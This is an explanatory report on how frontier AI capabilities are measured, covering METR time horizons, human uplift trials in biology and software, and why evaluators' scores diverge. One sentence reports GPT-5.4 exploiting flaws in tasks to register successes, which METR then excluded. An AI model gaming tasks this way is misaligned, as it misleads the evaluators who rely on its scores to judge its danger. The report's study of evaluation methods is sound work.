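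Adding longer tasks would help, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, says that the suite needs them. But timing one 40-hour task with three people takes 120 hours of skilled work if all three finish, and many people would not. Realistic long tasks also tend to have complicated goals and to need grading by hand.

Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that the time horizon may stop being a useful measure at around several weeks of human labour. One person has to debug a failing test, because each step depends on the last, but several people can share a month-long project. METR already counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a model that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself.

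Cotra doubts that splitting up long projects would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need. This would account for work that people can do in parallel, but timing whole teams would presumably cost even more.

### METR's update of November 20, 2026

METR next tried to extend the scale using publicly available models and work relevant to speeding up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. The suite now includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.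 If METR has estimated any of the new tasks' lengths instead of timing people, errors in the estimates for the longest tasks could still distort the trend.

Time horizons continued to grow rapidly on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was roughly 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year, compared with just over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original study. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a 24-hour horizon, but by March Cotra already considered that much too low.

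The open-ended tasks tested judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

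Part of the gap probably comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and METR's original tasks all had such answers. Developers can train heavily on similar problems, so METR would need tasks more realistic than the developers' own to avoid overestimating how well models do ordinary work. METR says this is hard in its note on the method's limits.

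OpenAI similarly reported, two days before METR's update, that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

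Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to a model. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because the long horizons in the comparison are extrapolations and the companies' tasks differ in kind from METR's. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

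### What a long horizon implies about dangerous ability

A short horizon can help rule out a danger that depends on long stretches of software work. If a model fails most one-hour programming tasks despite good elicitation, it is unlikely to be able to run an AI research project by itself, or to copy itself to new computers and keep itself running there. A long horizon doesn't rule out these abilities, but it doesn't establish them either, because the dangerous task may need judgement, cooperation with people or physical work that the suite doesn't test.

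METR has used the trend as well as the horizon to assess risk. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR asked whether the model was the kind of small advance on GPT-5 that it had already judged to be low-risk, then extended its assessment to models that might follow over the next six months. Such a forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. From the model's horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, the horizon would reach almost five hours in six months if it doubled every seven months, and about eight and a half hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. METR's conclusion applied only if the trend did not break suddenly.

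The significance of a 50% success rate depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only one success, but an attacker whose first mistake alerts the defenders needs a far more reliable model. Retrying doesn't always help. GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, whereas if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success.

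Horizons also differ between kinds of work. Using the same method, METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A model with a week-long software horizon might therefore struggle with an attack that requires clicking through unfamiliar programs. The software horizon also does not indicate whether the invented model could help a novice rescue a failed laboratory procedure.

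The software horizon is much more relevant to a threshold about automating AI research, but a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research. A model whose horizon doubles may need help half as often but leave its users with more complicated failures to fix. To estimate the speed-up, an evaluator would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model, checking its work and finishing the job by hand.

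## What do trials of people working with AI add to a baseline?

A human baseline measures how people perform without the model, but the attacker feared in the invented case is a novice with access to it. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps by comparing people who have access to it with similar people who do not.

Evaluators need to ask separately whether the model beats a person, whether people with the model do better than people without it, and whether that gain makes serious harm more likely. A model can beat every novice without helping any of them if they misunderstand its advice. A model that is worse than its user overall can still help by catching a mistake. Even a large gain may not make serious harm more likely if attackers would still fail at some other step.

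Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Suppose novices score 30% alone, the model scores 60% alone, and novices with the model score 50%. Without the model-only condition, evaluators would see that the model raised the novices' score by 20 points, but not that the novices would have done better to copy its answers.

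### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Evaluators can express uplift as a difference (the score with AI minus the score without it) or as a ratio (the score with AI divided by the score without it). Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which they call U, because it is easy to understand and allows comparisons between tests that use different scales. The two measures can lead to opposite verdicts, as these invented success rates show:

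| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard for novices | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |
| Moderately hard for novices | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2 |

A developer would flag only the very hard task if it looked for ratios of 5 or more, and only the moderately hard one if it looked for differences above 20 points. The difference is more useful to someone who can estimate how many people will attempt the task, since 100 attempts would produce 8 extra successes on the very hard task and 40 on the moderately hard one. The ratio is more useful to someone who knows how often the harm happens now and wants to know how much AI would multiply it.

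The ratio of success rates with and without AI is unstable when few people succeed without AI. If one of 50 people succeeds without AI and five of 50 succeed with it, the ratio is 5. One more success in the group without AI would halve the ratio to 2.5, while the difference would fall only from 8 percentage points to 6.

If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible, which calls for the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable if the task is impossible without AI, but a small trial can't show that it is. Even if a tenth of novices could do the task unaided, there would be a 35% chance that nobody in a group of ten succeeded.

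### How a trial works

To run a trial for the invented model, the developer would recruit people about as skilled as the attacker it is worried about, then randomly assign each of them to work with or without the model. If participants chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic might all choose the model, and the results would reflect their enthusiasm as well as the model's help. Evaluators sometimes have each person do some tasks with AI and others without it. This removes differences in ability between the groups, but people may use what they learned from the model in the tasks they do without it.

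The control group, which works without the model, should have whatever an attacker would otherwise use. Anthropic compares AI with the internet because the internet is the most accessible alternative. The group with AI should have the internet too, or the trial would measure the effect of replacing the internet with AI. Evaluators also have to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, because control participants who use AI make the uplift look smaller. If the threat model assumes that attackers can get around the safeguards, the group with AI needs a version of the model without safeguards.

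The length of the trial matters because people take time to learn how to use a model, and because a control group with enough time may find the same information on its own. The evaluators should choose the main outcome in advance, and graders should not know which participants had AI. Participants will always know, because a chatbot has no placebo equivalent, and those who expect it to help may try harder.

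A trial also needs enough participants to detect the effects that matter. Its power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, to keep false negatives rare. They also warn against treating a statistically insignificant result as evidence of safety. To claim that a model is safe, evaluators should set a limit in advance and show that the data rule out any effect above it.

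*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot study, argues that evaluators should use such trials to describe how AI changes people's work instead of seeking a single statistical verdict, because regulators and designers don't currently need a go or no-go answer. Description helps explain a result, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs something close to a go or no-go answer.

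Uplift trials, like baselines, have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether uplift on a substitute predicts uplift on the real task by measuring both for many pairs of tasks, and they propose a minimum correlation of 0.25. This minimum is low, because at that level uplift on one task accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other.

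### Anthropic's biology planning trials

In 2025 Anthropic ran several small trials in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon but did no laboratory work. In the trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants had 12 hours over two days. The control group could use the internet, and the other group could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

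For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic recruited some participants from its own staff and others through an outside company, Sepal, and the system card reports the two groups' scores separately. The later trials for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 used only outside recruits, from Sepal and Mercor, in groups of eight to ten.

| Model | Participants | Without Claude | With Claude | Difference | Ratio |
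|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 30 points | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Outside recruits | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 26 points | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside recruits | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Outside recruits | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.5 |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, staff gained 4 points more than outside recruits, but the difference is probably too small to need an explanation. If each group had ten people and the ± figures are standard deviations, the gap has a standard error of about 10 points. The groups may also have used different versions of the model, since Anthropic tested several. If the difference is real, staff might have known better how to use Claude, had more relevant knowledge, or tried harder.

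The near-identical ratios are weak evidence that the result didn't depend on using Anthropic's own staff. They don't show that internal and external evaluators agree, because Anthropic ran the trials with both groups and Deloitte graded both. Comparing staff who had Claude with outsiders who didn't would also be a mistake, because part of the resulting ratio of 2.4 would come from differences between the people.

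Averages can hide the most worrying individual results. One staff member using Claude scored 91%, although Anthropic reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. For the later trials, its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 adds that a difference of 80 points would also create significant additional risk. But the control group scored 25%, so even perfect scores with Claude would have given a ratio of only 4 and a difference of 75 points, both below these upper limits. The results could have crossed only the 2.8 limit, which corresponds to an average score of 70% with Claude.

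Opus 4's average of 63% fell short of that, but Anthropic judged the score too close to rule out dangerous capability and released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. The trial's small size supports that caution. With nine people per group, and if we again read the ± figures as standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.7.

The scoring rubric also affected the results. Under an updated rubric, Deloitte put the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.53 instead of about 2.1. The improvement from that model to Opus 4 was therefore larger than the original figures suggest, from 1.53 to 2.53. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of published trials lists another Anthropic trial, with a different task, in which Opus 4's ratio was 1.82. It also lists an OpenAI study of 100 people, which found a ratio of 1.15 that was not statistically significant.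 The OpenAI study was the only one in the review with publicly available data.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A written plan can't show whether its author could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of practical work, which was then the largest and longest trial of its kind. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. Their tasks modelled parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

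Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All participants had already received the same four-hour lesson in using AI, but they got no laboratory instruction beyond safety training. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

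The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI considerably reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them. The difference was about −1 percentage point, with an interval from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points.

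The trial lacked the power to detect moderate effects because far fewer people succeeded than its designers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would very probably have detected a fivefold increase in the success rate, though, and the confidence interval excludes an increase that large.

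Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also reached that goal about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the result of the planned analysis.

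The laboratory was also easier than real life in some ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up equipment, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. A real attacker might have more time and more practice with AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

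### Why question-based tests had suggested more help

Before the trial, AI models had outperformed experts on many biology tests. Epoch AI found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests relevant to biological risk had become too easy for AI models. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Evaluators could have concluded from these results that novices with such models would do much better in the laboratory.

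Giving novices AI does greatly improve their answers to questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers, mainly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, used eight sets of computer-based tasks. On three of the four sets that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it. But only ten people did the written tests, so the result depends heavily on how those ten used AI.

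Both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Differences between the models therefore don't explain why AI made participants about four times as accurate on questions but had little measurable effect on the main laboratory outcome. One likely reason is that laboratory work also requires practical skill. Participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like.

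Novices also struggled to get the best from the models. In the question-based study, AI models alone often beat novices who had AI. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to diagnose a problem. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would not necessarily have improved the results.

Some of the models' advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND of what participants asked the models and what they then did. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as getting the planning step right, but the new analysis found that only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with the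 21% implied by the original count of 56. The models' errors, as well as the novices' inexperience, therefore explain part of the disappointing result.

### Keeping up with new models

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly written requests. The 2025 trial is therefore poor evidence that a current model would give novices little help. But better advice doesn't prove greater uplift, because novices would still have to follow it, and only a new trial could measure the combined effect.

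Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. One of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that four frontier models came out during the trial, and that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The author considers the shortage of skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since a leading set of biology test questions cost even more, at $2.9 million.

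One proposal is to run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. If a trial showed more uplift than expected, the developer could strengthen its safeguards. This would not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer couldn't withdraw it. The proposal also assumes that a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

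Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from test scores, using a formula fitted to past trials. A developer would run a new trial only when the prediction exceeded a set limit, or as an occasional check. But fitting the formula requires many comparable trials, and published trials have used different tasks, participants and scoring. The gap between test scores and laboratory results also suggests that a formula fitted to trials that scored written plans could badly overestimate practical uplift.

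### From uplift to harm

Even a precise measurement of uplift doesn't show how much more likely an attack becomes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how uplift affects the likelihood of an attack. Thirty were biosecurity experts, 17 were virologists, and 30 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

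Before learning the results, the median respondent expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. This is a reason to be cautious about expert opinion on what novices can do, including opinion used to set a capability threshold.

The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the results. They also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 5% of people succeeded without AI and 25% with it. For that fivefold uplift, their median estimate was 0.7%, only about double the original 0.3%. That makes sense if laboratory skill is one of several obstacles.

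These estimates are still opinions, and they vary widely. In the original survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. So a developer can know fairly accurately how much a model helps novices and still be very unsure how much that help affects public safety.

### METR's trials of software developers

Uplift trials can also help evaluators judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, although the best-known example, METR's 2025 trial, involved ordinary software work. It used AI tools from February to June of that year. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the summary quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

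Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Yet after the trial they estimated that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

That result is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures.

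The main reason is that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them unaided. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven and 80% on the other three. The true average saving is 31%, but if the developer withholds those three, the trial will measure only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

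Timing tasks had also become harder. A developer can give an AI agent a task and work on something else while it runs, so it is no longer clear what counts as time spent on one task. Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, or took on different kinds of tasks. METR now considers this trial method unreliable for measuring the speed-up.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It could also have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

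### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper than running a trial. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. A person may write three times as much code without producing three times as much useful code, so an evaluator who asked only about speed would overestimate AI's contribution to research.

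People who have just done a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. In a 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but METR's trial measured a slowdown at about that time. The survey and the trial could both be right, since they covered different people and different outcomes, but we can't tell from the survey whether they are.

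Evaluators can't correct for this by assuming that people always exaggerate. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it was helping. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The same model could therefore seem more or less useful depending on whom an evaluator asked and when.

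If staff overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, a developer may wrongly conclude that a model has crossed a threshold for automating research. If they have grown so used to AI that they no longer notice its help, the developer may miss a real acceleration. In a small staff survey, such as Anthropic's of 16 people, a few unusual answers can also change the result.

People report what they did more reliably than how much time AI saved them. Developers told METR that they were holding back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, which METR could not have learned from the recorded times.

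## Why do two evaluators get different results from the same model?

In the invented case, the developer might measure a score of 60% and conclude that the model is below the threshold, while an outside nonprofit measures 75% and concludes that it is above. They may disagree about how well the model performs or about what a given score implies about danger. To find out which, each can say what they would conclude if the other's score were correct. Further testing could settle the matter if the developer would accept that a model scoring 75% had crossed the threshold, but more testing of this kind would not help if the developer would still judge the model safe at that score.

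### Differences in measurement

Evaluators who name the same model may have tested different versions or settings of it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI changed several published scores within hours of announcing GPT-6 Astra. One change raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 5.5% to 11.5% on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench. OpenAI later said the higher score came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy, so an outsider testing the commercial product might have found only about half the score OpenAI reported.

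Elicitation can make an even larger difference. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

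Prompts usually matter less, but they can still shift a score. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, run by government testing bodies, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts on Intercode, a set of hacking exercises. A prompt asking for a chain of thought lowered one model's success rate from 67.5% to 62%.

How much a larger computing budget helps depends on how the model uses it. One model in the joint exercise ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a harder set of hacking tasks. Yet raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely helped, because the model kept repeating plans that had already failed. Evaluators therefore need to try several budgets before deciding that a larger one is unnecessary.

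When an attacker can retry, OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If each attempt costs $20 and 2% of attempts succeed, a success costs $1,000 on average. An evaluator who reports only the 2% success rate may make the model seem harmless, although many attackers could afford $1,000.

Task selection includes deciding what to do with faulty tasks. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two models tested for hacking ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, so it isn't obvious whether to keep them. An evaluator who drops them will report a higher score than one who counts them as failures.

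Two evaluators with identical transcripts can still report different results if they use different scoring rules. In the joint exercise, one model had both successes and failures on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks. An evaluator who counts a task as solved after any success would include all 39, while one who requires success on every attempt would include none, so their scores would differ by 49 percentage points. For the other model, the difference would be 57 points.

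Evaluators also need a rule for scoring cheating. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tasks.

Evaluators also need a rule for scoring problems affected by technical failures. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on 48 very hard mathematics problems, connection errors affected eight of them, and Epoch generally marked such problems wrong. The model solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%.

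Finally, graders may disagree about the same answer. In another part of the joint exercise, two AI models graded whether other models had behaved safely when faced with attempted fraud or requests for private information. The AI graders disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages.

### How much can a run of failures rule out?

Two evaluators can do everything identically and still get different results by chance. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts at a dangerous task. An evaluator who makes 10 attempts has a 35% chance of seeing no success (0.9^10), while one who makes 50 has about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50). If two evaluators make 10 attempts each, there is a 45% chance that exactly one will see the model succeed, and they could then publish opposite findings about whether the model can do the task.

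A run of failures can't show that the success rate is zero, but it does support an upper limit. The limit at 95% confidence is the success rate p at which n failures in a row would happen just 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A success rate above about 14% would produce 20 straight failures less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of failures approximates this threshold, giving 15% here.

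| Attempts, all failures | Chance of this result if the true rate is 10% | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3% |

An upper limit of 14% is not very reassuring if an attacker can retry. At that success rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If a model always succeeds on a tenth of tasks and always fails on the rest, an evaluator who picks one task at random and tries it 50 times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures, while one who tries 50 different tasks once each has a 0.5% chance. In the joint exercise, uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so spending a limited budget on more tasks is often better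 than spending it on more attempts per task.

Chance raises scores when evaluators report only their best run. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five runs will average about 3.5 points above the model's typical score. OpenAI said in its announcement of Astra that the model's scores were the maximum at any reasoning effort. Choosing the best setting is reasonable when looking for a model's limits, but evaluators should then run that setting again, because its first score probably includes some luck.

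### The gap in o3's FrontierMath scores

An older example shows how hard it can be to explain a discrepancy afterwards. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream that covered its performance on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that existing models scored below 2%, but that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test time settings", according to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. Epoch tested the released o3 and got about 10%, which it published on April 18, 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

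Chance is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's score probably came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290, which gives the 15-point gap a standard error of about 4 points. At least three other things differed:

- **The model.** OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the model it had shown in December, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI tests. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general, as Candid.Technology reported.
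- **The computing budget.** OpenAI also indicated that the released model could not use as much computing power per question as the December version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a larger budget and a more powerful internal harness as possible causes of the gap.
- **The questions.** Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used the 180 problems in a November 2024 version of the benchmark, while Epoch used 290 from a February 2025 version.

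The change of questions probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included nearly all of those problems, the model would still have scored about 15% by repeating that performance and failing every added problem.

The computing budget has better evidence behind it as an explanation. According to a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's. If that score came from the December model running with less computing power, as seems likely, the budget alone could explain most of the gap. But Epoch had no part in OpenAI's tests and could only suggest causes. To separate them, someone would have had to run both models on the same problems with the same budget.

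OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark made the discrepancy look worse. The company had commissioned 300 of the problems and had the solutions to all but a planned holdout set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known this. If solutions had leaked into o3's training data, they could have inflated OpenAI's result, but they would probably have inflated Epoch's too, unless the leak affected only the December model.

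Neither figure reflects how well current models perform. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier.

### Differences in meaning

Evaluators who agree on a model's score may compare it with different groups of people. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model plays relative to a human baseline, which ARC Prize defines as the median number of moves among people who completed each level, excluding those who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's harness, which is far below the baseline set by people who finished but only about 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

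Evaluators can also reach different conclusions because they interpret a threshold's wording differently. If a threshold refers to "meaningful help" for novices, one evaluator may accept better answers to biology questions as enough, while another may require more success in the laboratory. Both could agree that the AI models of 2025 helped novices much more with questions than in the laboratory, and still disagree about whether the models crossed the threshold.

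Prior beliefs matter most when the evidence is weak. Two evaluators might see the same 20 failures and agree that this result is five times as likely from a model without the capability as from a model with it. One might have started with a 20% estimate that the model had the capability, and the other with 70%, perhaps after watching colleagues use it. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, their estimates should fall to about 5% and 32%, so they would still disagree widely even though both had updated correctly.

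The two evaluators may also require different levels of confidence before clearing a model. If both required the chance of danger to be below 10%, the first would clear this model and the second would not. If both required it to be below 1%, neither would clear the model.

### How evaluators can reconcile their results

Two evaluators who want to find the cause of a discrepancy can take the following steps:

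1. Exchange transcripts, settings and grades. Reading the failed attempts may reveal refusals, missing files or an exhausted budget before anyone reruns a test.
2. Rerun a shared set of questions on the same checkpoint, with each evaluator keeping their own method. If the gap disappears, the model version or the choice of questions probably caused it.
3. Swap elicitation methods, so that each evaluator runs the other's harness and prompts.
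4. Regrade a sample of answers blind. The graders should not know which evaluator produced an answer or what grade it first received.
5. Change one remaining factor at a time, such as the token limit, with enough attempts to distinguish its effect from chance.
6. State what disagreement remains and what evidence would resolve it.

For the invented model, the evaluators might find that the nonprofit's harness accounts for 8 of the 15 points and lenient grading for another 4, leaving 3 points that could easily be chance. They would then agree that the nonprofit had found a real ability that the developer had missed, but had overstated its size.

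Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination. For example, a larger budget may make no difference with a harness that deletes the model's notes but help considerably with one that keeps them. Evaluators should test both harnesses with both budgets if they have the resources.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how a team at Princeton went through much of this process in December 2025. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Using its standard harness, the team had reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. Researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that some of the grades were wrong. The team spent three days checking.

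Changing the harness raised the score to 78%. The team then regraded eight tasks by hand, accepting answers that its automatic grader had rejected over tiny rounding differences or reasonable interpretations of vague instructions. It also removed one task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

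The grading errors had mattered little when the best models scored around 20%, because those models rarely got far enough to expose them. The team described correcting only answers wrongly marked as failures. A blind regrade would also have checked for answers wrongly marked as passes.

Opus 4.5 did much better with Claude Code than with Princeton's harness, but the older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better with Princeton's harness than with Claude Code. The team suspected either that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models hindered stronger ones, but it could not tell which.

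The government testing institutes built a similar comparison into their joint exercise. For the hacking tests, they first ran the same models with agreed settings, including 10 attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then changed different settings. Planning the comparison in advance is easier than working out the cause of a gap in results later, although the exercise covered only two models.

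### Should outside bodies take over measurement?

Some people propose that outside organizations run the tests that developers now run and report themselves. Supporters point to car crash tests, in which an independent body tests every maker's vehicles in the same way. There is a strong case that this would make results easier to compare. OpenAI has reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, for only 477 of its 500 tasks, while Anthropic has used all 500, so the two companies' scores are not directly comparable. An outside body would also have less reason to keep rerunning a test until the score looked good.

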